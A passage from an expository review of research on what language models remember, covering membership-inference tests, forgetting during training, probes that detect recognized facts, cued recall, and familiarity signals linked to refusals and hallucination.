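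That prediction applies to an average text and a simple cut-off on the loss. Hayes and colleagues tested models trained on 20 tokens per weight, well beyond seven, and LiRA still did better than guessing by using reference models, which can reveal a trace that the loss alone does not.

### Old texts and new texts

Many earlier studies reported much stronger recognition, but their non-members were usually texts from after a model's training cut-off, which also differ from the members in topic and vocabulary. For example, a reader can tell from the topic, without testing the model, that an article about an election held after the cut-off was not in the training data.

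*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which classifiers with no access to the model beat the best published membership tests on several such benchmarks. Al Sahili and colleagues describe a similar result from another group, whose classifier only counted words and was almost perfect. High scores on those benchmarks are therefore not evidence of memory, though the models may still have had some memory of the older texts.

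One remedy is to take members and non-members from the same collection. Some critics object that this deliberately minimises the differences between them, which departs from the usual definition of the task. This may matter to an investigator who will accept any clue to where a text came from. But in a test of what a model remembers, a difference in date or subject is a source of error, and removing it makes the test fairer.

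If a model does poorly on a fair test, either it has kept no trace of the text or the test cannot detect that trace. To tell these apart, Banaei and colleagues repeated part of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Using details the institute had published, they trained a second model on the last 50 billion tokens in the same order, but replaced about 0.1% of those tokens with their own documents. They had paired similar documents and randomly chosen which one in each pair the model would read. The institute's original model, which had read neither document in any pair at this stage, served as the reference.

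The main results concern 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, which read one document from each pair once. This single reading raised the document's natural log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token relative to its unread partner. The read document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

The trace is tiny, though. An increase of 0.0221 multiplies a token's probability by about 1.02. This makes a 50-token passage about three times as likely, compared with 9,100 times in the cookery example. A model that was very unlikely to write the passage before is therefore still very unlikely to write it.

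Over a whole document the small gains add up, but so do changes unrelated to reading it. The unread partners also became more probable because the model had read similar documents, and the size of this change varied widely between documents. Unread scientific papers from arXiv gained 0.0421 per token, while reading a particular arXiv paper added only 0.0232. Without comparable unread papers, an investigator could easily mistake general improvement for memory of a specific paper. A model in Orhan's study showed a similar change when it came to prefer random words in general.

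With the original model as the reference, Banaei and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% they identified only 3.8% of the documents the model had read. If one candidate document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of those flagged would be false alarms. Nobody has such an exact reference outside an experiment. Using a model trained on the same data in a different order as the reference worked almost as well, with an AUC of 0.745, but using the loss alone gave 0.519.

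Recognition also varied with the type of document. With a separate cut-off for each type and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test identified 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Combining documents helped much more. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the model had trained on one side of the pairs. A publisher with comparable unpublished texts and a good reference model might therefore be able to show that a model had trained on its collection, even if it could not prove this for any single text.

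Repeated reading strengthened the trace. For arXiv papers, the average gain grew almost in proportion to the number of times the model read them:

| Times read | Average gain per token | How many times likelier a 50-token passage becomes | Papers identified at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 3 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 7 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 55 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 2,900 | 79% |

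The third column is the exponential of 50 times the gain in the second column. The detection rates are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs. Even so, eight readings were enough to identify most papers, even though the gain was still smaller than in the cookery example, where a random sample had about an 8 in a trillion chance of reproducing the passage.

Exact recall usually takes more repetition. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inserted sequences into the training of existing models and found that the models needed a non-trivial amount of repetition to memorise them word for word. But in the largest model that Prashanth and colleagues examined, which had 12 billion weights, about 11% of the sequences it could complete exactly were neither highly duplicated nor simple patterns, compared with about 4%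 in the smallest model.

### The trace is strongest where the model is wrong

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller body of text, leaves much clearer traces. It also gives the best evidence of which parts of a text the recognition comes from. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compared fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning. Most of the evidence of membership was at positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction was not the true next token.

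The reason lies in how training changes a model. At each position, a training step pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to

1 − p

where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If p is 0.95, the push is 0.05. If p is 0.1, it is 0.9, or 18 times as strong. A token that the model already expects has little to gain from training, whereas an unexpected one can gain a lot and still not become the top prediction.

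Suppose training raises the probability of the correct token from 10% to 25%, but another token has 40%. The increase is good evidence that the model has seen the text. Greedy decoding will still choose the other token, so the output will stop matching the text at that point. Recognition can therefore use evidence from positions where recall fails.

Ilić and colleagues checked the explanation by counting how often fine-tuning had improved the rank of the correct token. In one model trained on Wikipedia articles, the rank improved at 69% of the wrongly predicted positions in training texts and 52% in unseen texts. At correctly predicted positions, the figures were 32% and 28%. Part of this contrast is inevitable, because a token already ranked first cannot rise further. But they also found that membership tests worked substantially better with the wrongly predicted positions than with the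 correctly predicted ones.

For the same model, their test identified 66.3% of the training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. The detection rate depended heavily on how the model was fine-tuned. On a set of news articles, the test identified 82.6% of the training texts when fine-tuning had adjusted all the model's weights, but only 1.5% when the developers used LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that trains a small number of added weights.

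These models were trained for several passes over small datasets, and Ilić and colleagues warn that the signal is far weaker and more diffuse in pretraining on web-scale data. The explanation should still apply to pretraining, because it uses the same kind of training step, but the detection rates do not carry over.

In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise the traces of fine-tuning. Its training examples came only from transformers, the design behind most current language models, but it also worked on models of three other designs, with AUCs between 0.94 and 0.97. The classifier relied more on how a model's predictions had changed since before fine-tuning than on the predictions themselves. This fits the results of Banaei and colleagues, whose tests also needed a second model to do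 much better than guessing.

### What a model forgets during training

Training on new text weakens the trace that earlier text left in a model. Hayes and colleagues found that texts used late in training were generally easier to identify than texts used early. Banaei and colleagues at first seemed to find almost no forgetting, because at the end of training, documents used early had nearly as large an effect as those used late.

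The scores at intermediate points in training showed how much the model had forgotten. Early documents left a large trace, because training starts with big adjustments to the weights and gradually makes them smaller, but only about 21% of that trace remained by the end. Documents from the last part of training left a much smaller trace, of which about 82% remained. The two effects happened to cancel out, so a test of the finished model alone would not have revealed the forgetting. Banaei and colleagues caution that a different training schedule could give a different balance.

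The remaining trace survived most of what developers do to turn a base model into a chatbot. Banaei and colleagues put both their models through the official OLMo 2 procedure, which includes training on example conversations and on data that mark one answer as preferable to another. On average, 89% of the effect of training on a document persisted after this procedure. A chatbot can therefore retain evidence of documents from its earlier training even if later training has changed how it answers questions.

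Recall also depends on when in training a model read a text, but older text is not always harder to recall. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* (2026) reports that text from the final phase of training was significantly easier to extract than earlier text, even though the models had seen it fewer times. Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, found that models memorised most at the beginning and the very end of training. The models often forgot sequences and memorised them again later, sometimes more than once. Sequences memorised early were the most likely to last.

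In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why some sequences need repetition and others do not. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and copies saved at many points in training. For each sequence, they estimated whether updates from other training data would raise or lower the model's loss on that sequence.

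Training on other data tended to undo the memory of sequences that occurred more than five times, so the model apparently needed the repetition to restore it. For memorised sequences that occurred five times or fewer, other data had little effect on average, so the memory could survive without reinforcement. The comparison supports this explanation but does not prove it, because it covers only 32 sequences of each kind per model and uses simulated updates.

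The same study shows that an all-or-nothing test of recall can miss much of what a model remembers. Eichin and colleagues counted a sequence as memorised if the finished model could complete its last 32 tokens exactly. In one model with a billion weights, the loss on these sequences separated from the loss on comparable sequences within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model predicted more than 80% of their tokens correctly, but many of the sequences still failed the exact test.

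Exact recall was also fragile. When Eichin and colleagues reran the same models, between 10% and 20% of the sequences that earlier researchers had listed as memorised were no longer reproduced exactly. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and Eichin and colleagues suspect that tiny numerical differences between computers were the cause. Such differences hardly affect a model's loss, but they can change which word greedy decoding produces.

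Loss and recall can even move in opposite directions. Developers sometimes average the weights of several versions of a model to make a better one. *Studying Memorization Dynamics* found that the loss of the merged models suggested less overfitting, meaning less dependence on particular training texts. Yet it was often easier to extract training text from a merged model than from any of the original versions.

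A model may also become able to reproduce a text it seemed to have forgotten. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, studied complex sequences that appeared only once in training. Some seemed forgotten, but the models could reproduce them later in training without another exposure. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. An extraction test partway through training can therefore fail on a text that the model can reproduce a few thousand steps later.

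## Can a model recognise a fact it cannot state?

People can state a fact in many ways, whereas a passage has one exact wording. A model that cannot quote any sentence about the capital of Australia may still answer "Canberra" when asked. One failed completion is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot recall a fact. Results depend heavily on which questions researchers ask, how many attempts they allow and how much help they give.

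### Right answers that 1,000 attempts do not produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, about 1,700 questions on who someone's spouse is, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. They chose these topics because each question has a single answer that is hard to guess. Each model answered every question once by greedy decoding and 1,000 times by random sampling, and another language model graded the answers. On average, a model's answers to 64% of the questions did not include the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the list of answers.

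They then scored every answer on the list and compared each right answer with each wrong one:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

K resembles the AUC, but it compares only answers to the same question, so a model gets no credit for telling easy questions from hard ones. If K is 1, every right answer scores above every wrong one, which the researchers call perfect knowledge of the fact.

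The value of K depends on the score. Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores, which need only the model's token probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model labels the answer as correct when given the question and answer together. Their internal score came from a probe that read the model's activations as it processed the question and answer. They define hidden knowledge as a higher K on an internal score than on any external one.

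For example, researchers asked the model Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of labelling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
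| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Yet the probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, so it ordered all eight pairs of right and wrong answers correctly.

The probe gave a higher average K than the best external score for all three models and all four types of question. The relative difference averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for Gemma. The best external score was always the probability that the model would label the answer correct. So the models were better at judging an answer than at generating it, and anyone with access to the token probabilities could have seen this without a probe.

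For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong answer, although the model never produced it. The figure was 7.2% on a stricter count, which required that no right answer appear in any wording and that the model give the reference answer a probability below 1%. The model may still be able to produce these answers, since an answer with a 0.3% chance per attempt would fail to appear in 1,000 attempts about 5% of the time.

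Recognition of this kind improved the models' answers only slightly. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of the questions, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. If the missing reference answers had been among the samples, the same method would have reached 32.0%. Al Sahili and colleagues had the same problem with passages, because scoring cannot be used to select a text that the model never generates.

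### What the probe may have learned

Gekhman and colleagues wanted the probe to reflect the model's knowledge of the facts, so they kept the test facts out of the probe's training data and trained it only on questions the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding. For each question, the probe saw that answer and a wrong one the model had also produced. If they had included questions the model got wrong, most right answers would have come from questions the model knew and most wrong ones from questions it did not, and the probe might have learned to tell those questions apart.

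It also seems unlikely that the probe simply favoured answers to which the model assigned a high probability. It could have learned this bias from its training examples, where every right answer was the model's own first choice, but the bias would have lowered the scores of answers the model never produced. Luck also explains little, at least for the questions about spouses. The models gave an average of more than 200 different answers to each of these, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

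The wording of the answers is harder to rule out. The wrong answers in the probe's training data were sampled at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more common, so they may have looked odd. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had small models write conclusions from logical premises and tried to predict which were correct. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted this at least as well as probes did, because the models often failed by writing fragments. Names of people and companies leave less room for such differences. Still, Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with scores based on the model's probabilities, not with a classifier that saw only the wording, so part of the 40% may reflect wording rather than memory.

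Villuri and colleagues' main experiment raises a different problem: knowledge can seem hidden when it is already partly visible in the model's own scores for each answer. They gave a model with 0.6 billion weights a set of 1,200 conclusions, half of which followed from the premises, and asked it to answer YES or NO to each. It answered YES every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the gap between the model's scores for YES and NO already gave an AUC of 0.887. The gap was larger for valid conclusions, but YES always scored higher, so the model never answered NO.

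Moving the cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the activations. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. With larger models from the same family, the probe's advantage over the model's own scores shrank to about 0.01. Part of the probe's high AUC came from some invalid conclusions sounding less plausible, rather than from checking the logic, since a probe still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises.

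A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking, and therefore K, unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues also compared the probe with the model's probability of labelling an answer correct, which is close to the score Villuri and colleagues used, but the two studies disagree about how much a probe adds to such a score. The logic problems were artificial, and both studies used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so it is unclear which result is more typical of current models.

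Some researchers use probes to look for answers that a model withholds. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. The method uses a model's activations to identify which of several candidate answers the model recognises. Across eight models, its balanced accuracy was 70% to 87%, compared with 28% to 40% for facts the models did not know and 25% for guessing. A high score could mean that a model is withholding the answer, or that it recognises the answer but cannot recall it.

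### Completing a fact in its original context

Probes need access to a model's activations, which the companies behind the strongest models rarely give to outsiders. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used only what models write, so they could test 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things that the article mentions in a certain order, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where it played its first gig.

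The test for whether a model had encoded a fact used the opening of the Wikipedia article, about 100 words on average, cut off just before the name that completes the fact. In one version the model continued the text, and in the other it answered a question placed after the text. It did each version eight times. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either version were right.

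They then asked four questions without the article. Two were direct questions, whose answer is the name that comes later in the article, and two were reverse questions, whose answer is the name that comes earlier. A model knew the fact only if it got all four right more than half the time. It first answered without thinking, meaning without writing out intermediate steps before the answer, and then with thinking. The results sort the facts into five profiles:

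| Profile | Completes the fact in context | Answers all four questions without thinking | Answers all four questions with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

The table leaves out facts that a model could state without thinking but could not complete in context. These made up less than 0.5% of cases, so the encoding test rarely missed a fact that a model could readily recall.

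The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11% to 12% even with it. Smaller models more often had not encoded the fact. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest model (1 billion weights) to 23% in the largest (27 billion), while a growing share of the errors involved facts that the models had encoded but could not recall.

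The gap was clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Earlier researchers usually attributed poor answers about rare facts to a lack of capacity to store them. For the strongest models, retrieval now seems to be the larger problem, at least for facts in Wikipedia.

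A fact counts as "encoded" here if the model can produce the answer itself when given the article's opening as a cue, so the test measures cued recall, not recognition. The study compares recall with a strong cue to recall with a weak one. The result fits Tulving and Thomson's principle for human memory, that a cue works if it matches what a person stored, but it does not show that the model would pick the right answer from a list.

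The article's opening might also let a model infer a name it never stored. Calderon and colleagues chose names that are hard to guess and did not allow thinking in the encoding test. The smallest model failed on 85% of the facts given the same text, so a weak model can seldom infer the name from it. But a stronger model can guess better, and some of the 95% to 98% may come from such guesses.

The scoring rules also widen the gap between encoding and recall, because encoding requires only one success out of two, while knowing a fact requires four out of four. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each of the four questions would pass all four only 75% of the time. But the rules don't explain the whole gap. GPT-5, answering without thinking, failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17.1% of the facts it had encoded, even though it could supply the same name in the context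 of the article.

### What thinking recovers

When models trained to think before answering did so, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. This is surprising because facts such as where Oasis first played can't be worked out from general principles.

Thinking may help simply by making a model's answers more varied, so that a right one is more likely to turn up. If so, the model should more often be right at least once in eight attempts, but it should not become right nearly every time. Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think improved on both measures. The larger Gemma 3 models had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step. They more often gave at least one right answer but were less often consistently right, as one would expect if their answers had only become more varied.

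Thinking might also help a model infer the answer from related facts. For example, a model might reason that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there and that new bands often played at it. However, Calderon and colleagues point out that thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. They concede that this is not conclusive, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. They still consider recall the simpler explanation for questions that take only one step to answer.

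Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular ones by 11.3 points. A test that does not allow thinking can therefore seriously underestimate how many facts a model can state.

### Reverse questions and multiple choice

A model may learn that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk and say so when asked about Oasis, yet fail to name the band when asked who first played at the Boardwalk. Berglund and colleagues documented this pattern and called it the reversal curse. Many researchers took it to mean that models store a fact in one direction only.

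Calderon and colleagues found that 12 of their 13 models had more trouble with reverse questions than direct ones when they had to produce the answer. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. When the models chose from four options instead, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions but have trouble recalling the answer in one of them. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2, which fits this account.

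The conclusion depends on the wrong options being equally hard to eliminate in both directions, and one of the published examples suggests they may not be. The bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the wrong options is Friends Again, which anyone can rule out by reading the question. The direct question asks for the bassist, and two of its wrong options are members of Friends Again, whom only someone who knows something about the bands could rule out. A reverse question could therefore be easier for reasons unrelated to memory, though one example cannot show how common this is among the 2,150 facts.

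An experiment with OLMo 2 suggests how well a model can score by elimination and guessing. The model's training data are public, so Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, were able to search them for the names in their questions. They also wrote four-option questions about events after the model's release and removed any that a version of the model had answered correctly without options. On the remaining questions, the three versions of the model scored between 33% and 44%, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing.

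On questions about things whose names appeared exactly once in the training data, accuracy rose from 54% for the smallest version to 68% for the largest. If guesses are right 25% of the time, the usual correction for guessing suggests that the smallest version recognised 38% of the answers and the largest 58%. If the scores on later events give a better estimate of how often guesses are right, these figures fall to about 30% and 44%. They are rough because the two sets of questions differ and the filtering kept the harder questions about later events. The training data may also contain the same facts under other names, which a search for exact names would miss. Even so, a single mention often seems to be enough for a model to do better than guessing when it is given the options.

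Ye and colleagues call this result "recognition-over-recall", but their accuracy figures come from multiple-choice questions, so they measure only recognition. The claim that the models failed to retrieve the facts is based on a probe, whose score ranked higher among the probe results than accuracy did among the accuracy results. Ye and colleagues warn that the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

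### Supplying the start of the answer

Hearing the first letter can help a person recall an answer that is on the tip of their tongue. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a similar cue on 16 open-weight models with 270 million to 72 billion weights. They started the model's response with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue by greedy decoding. The general-knowledge questions came from three English collections. The main results exclude one-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

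The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected 46% of 4,628 errors and made 5.5% of the correct answers wrong. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected a similar share of them, between 40% and 50% for every model except the three least accurate. It also improved accuracy in all seven languages of another test, though by less in languages such as Arabic and Russian, where the first token often covers less of the answer.

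Starting the response for the model did not cause the improvement. A random first token lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on average. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. A neutral opening phrase made almost no difference in one of those two models.

The obvious objection is that the right first token reveals part of the answer. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without knowing it. If this cue worked mainly by revealing the answer, it should have helped most when only one answer began with its token. Sok and colleagues counted how many different answers in a collection began with the same token. On questions where none of the model's own likely first tokens could begin the right answer, they compared the result with the cue to the best result the model could have reached from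 those likely tokens. The cue's advantage was about 8 points when only one answer began with its token, but 10 to 16 points when 2 to 20 answers did. This counts against the simplest form of the objection, although a token that 20 answers share still narrows the choice a great deal.

### The crossed-cue control

Sok and colleagues ran another experiment, on four models, to separate what the model recognises from what the cue reveals. They again used questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely ones. They paired questions whose answers were of the same type, such as two places or two people, and tested each question separately with the first token of its own answer and the first token of its partner's answer. If the Olympics question had a partner whose answer was London, the model would continue once from "P" and once from "L".

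The main comparison covers questions for which the model had originally given the two starts probabilities within a factor of about 2.7 of each other. Each token served as the right cue for one question and the wrong cue for the other. This matters because some tokens lead to a confident continuation whatever the question. After "Leon", for instance, a model may write "ardo".

Giving a model the start of an answer usually changed its answer, whether that start was right or wrong. Llama 3.1 8B changed 74% of its answers after the right start and 78% after the wrong one, so a changed answer is not a sign of recognition. Sok and colleagues also compared how confidently the models continued each start, using entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. The four models continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give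 50%. If the cue had only supplied the beginning of an answer, the models should have been equally confident after either start.

The preference is clear but modest. If the models recognised the right start in some cases and chose at random in the rest, they recognised it between a fifth and a third of the time. The control also does not rule out partial knowledge. A model that links the 1900 Olympics with France, but has not stored the host city, might also continue "P" more confidently than "L". For Llama 3.1 8B, the preference remained when Sok and colleagues matched the answers by narrower types, such as cities with cities, but even two cities can differ in how well they fit a question.

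Sok and colleagues also checked whether the models could reach the same answers by reasoning, without a cue. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right answer in at least one of 16 reasoned attempts for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70-billion-weight version, the figures were 62% and 47%. The models can therefore produce many of the answers that the cue recovers without being given the cue. Sok and colleagues go further and treat one success in 16 attempts as a sign that the model has encoded the fact, though one right answer in 16 can be a lucky guess. They attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues, who used a much stricter one. It required a model to complete the fact in its original context more than half the time, without thinking.

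### Why models rarely find the right start unaided

Sok and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could find the right answer by trying many starts and keeping the most confident continuation, since a model might continue the right start more confidently than a wrong one. For each question, they had the model continue from the most probable token starting with each of the 26 letters and 10 digits, which gave 36 candidate answers. At least one candidate was right for 64% of the questions, but choosing the candidate to which the model gave the highest overall probability raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. An ordinary search method that tracks several promising answers at once reached 53.0%.

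The crossed-cue control leaves out the competitor that leads to wrong answers, which is the model's own wrong start. On questions where the model's own first character was wrong, it continued the right character more confidently than a typical alternative 83% of the time, but more confidently than its own wrong choice only 40% of the time. The model can often tell a right start from an arbitrary wrong one, but not from the wrong one it chose. The Volvo question shows the same kind of competition, since the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" only about 1%.

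A cue from outside removes this competitor, which is why it can correct so many errors. A user who does not know how the answer begins cannot supply that cue, so the corrected errors do not measure what the model would tell that user.

### Facts outside the encyclopedia

These experiments all use questions with short, agreed answers, mostly names. Calderon and colleagues removed any fact whose answer was ambiguous or likely to change. They took even their rare facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour as training data, and they caution that their results may not apply to other sources. A fact that appears in only a few technical papers might be hard to recall for the same reason as a rare Wikipedia fact, or the model might never have encoded it.

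Knowing how to do something differs even more from the knowledge in these tests. A procedure has many steps, the right step may depend on what happened before, and more than one way may work. Choosing a correct step from four options would not show that a model could produce the whole sequence. A first-token cue has no clear equivalent for such a task, and Sok and colleagues leave longer answers to future work, even for factual questions. None of these studies tested whether the gap between recognition and recall is wider or narrower for specialist or procedural knowledge.

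## Can something seem familiar to a model that knows nothing more about it?

In Orhan's recognition test, the experimenter computes the loss, and the model does not use it. Researchers have also found signals of familiarity in the activations a model computes while processing a question. These signals can change what the model writes, including whether it answers.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

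In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into thousands of features, most of which are inactive on any given text. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. For instance, one responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same features distinguished known from unknown names across all four kinds of name.

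Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour by strengthening them while a chat model with 2 billion weights was asked 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined to answer almost every time when they strengthened the unknown-name feature. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model invented facts about a player who does not exist. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

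The features also affected how the model looks up facts. Some parts of the model copy information from the position of the name to the position where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these parts draw less on the name, even for known names.

Ferrando and colleagues sorted the names by whether the model could answer questions about them, so the features they found may track available facts as much as familiarity. Separating the two requires names that are familiar to the model but for which it lacks the fact being asked about.

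### A familiar name and a missing fact

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described such a case in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt was not formatted as a conversation, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It had no information about a Michael Batkin, but the next word was likely to be a sport. When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, the model replied that it could not find a record of him.

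The researchers traced this refusal to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for him activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model writes "Basketball".

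On this account, a model invents an answer when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default refusal but the model lacks the requested fact. The model named a famous paper that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did not write when asked for one of his papers. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The model declined to answer when asked the same question about a less famous researcher.

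The researchers tested the account by changing the features' activity. Strengthening the known-answer features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin. Weakening them sometimes made it express uncertainty about Jordan, and eventually made it decline the Karpathy question. But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question. The changes also generally had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

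The Karpathy case is a single example, and the model had some knowledge of him. It chose a paper from the right field, so it seems to have learned what he works on but not which papers he wrote.

### Famous athletes and wrong biographies

A Polish experiment separates familiarity from knowledge more clearly. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four models from the Bielik family about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes, and measured how concentrated each model's activations were before it began to answer. This measure distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUC of at least 0.94 in all four models. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, did about as well on this as the largest.

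Their answers differed much more. Under a strict standard, which required five correct answers out of five, the four models correctly described 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the famous athletes, from the smallest model to the largest. This standard also failed some answers that a length limit had cut off. A more lenient standard, which still counted significant invented achievements as errors, gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. For most of the famous athletes, the smallest model had a clear internal sign of familiarity but could not reliably give a one-sentence description. Only two of the 2,520 answers were refusals, although two thirds of the questions were about obscure or invented people.

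Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) extended the work to twelve models from four families. In the largest model of each family, a probe separated real names from invented ones with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.93. A classifier given only the spelling reached 0.79, so the probe may partly have detected how natural a name looks. Three of these four models never declined to answer in 1,600 responses each, so a model can have a familiarity signal that doesn't visibly affect whether it answers.

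The fourth, Gemma 4 12B, did decline, and changing the signal strongly affected how often it refused. Brzezinka shifted the model's activations along the direction that separates well-known athletes from the rest. Shifting them towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifting them the other way cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. Random shifts of the same size only garbled the text. But Brzezinka used the same names to find the direction and to test it, so the effect may be smaller on new names.

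Gemma's refusals also depended on the kind of subject it was asked about. In a separate test, the model declined 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time when asked about cities. Brzezinka attributes the difference to a policy of caution about biographies.

### Evidence against a single mechanism

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, found that whether a model answers a question about an unfamiliar name depends a lot on what is asked, which suggests that familiarity with the name is not the only factor. They asked four models 15 types of question about made-up subjects, such as which country a landmark is in or who runs a company. For each type, they measured how well one simple formula, the same for every subject, could predict the model's internal representation of the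 answer from its representation of the subject. The better the formula worked, the more often the model invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

Lu and colleagues suggest that for some types of question the model can easily produce a plausible answer for any name. For example, when asked where the non-existent Tedoso Hall is, one model answered "United States". The result is a correlation across only 15 types of question, and some types have a few very common answers that are easy to guess. The correlation persisted when they controlled for how real the made-up names looked.

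Fame alone also explains errors poorly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave models a choice between two scientists. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all the questions, but in only 45% to 57% of the questions the models got wrong. If models simply preferred the more familiar name, the share among their errors should have been higher than 61%.

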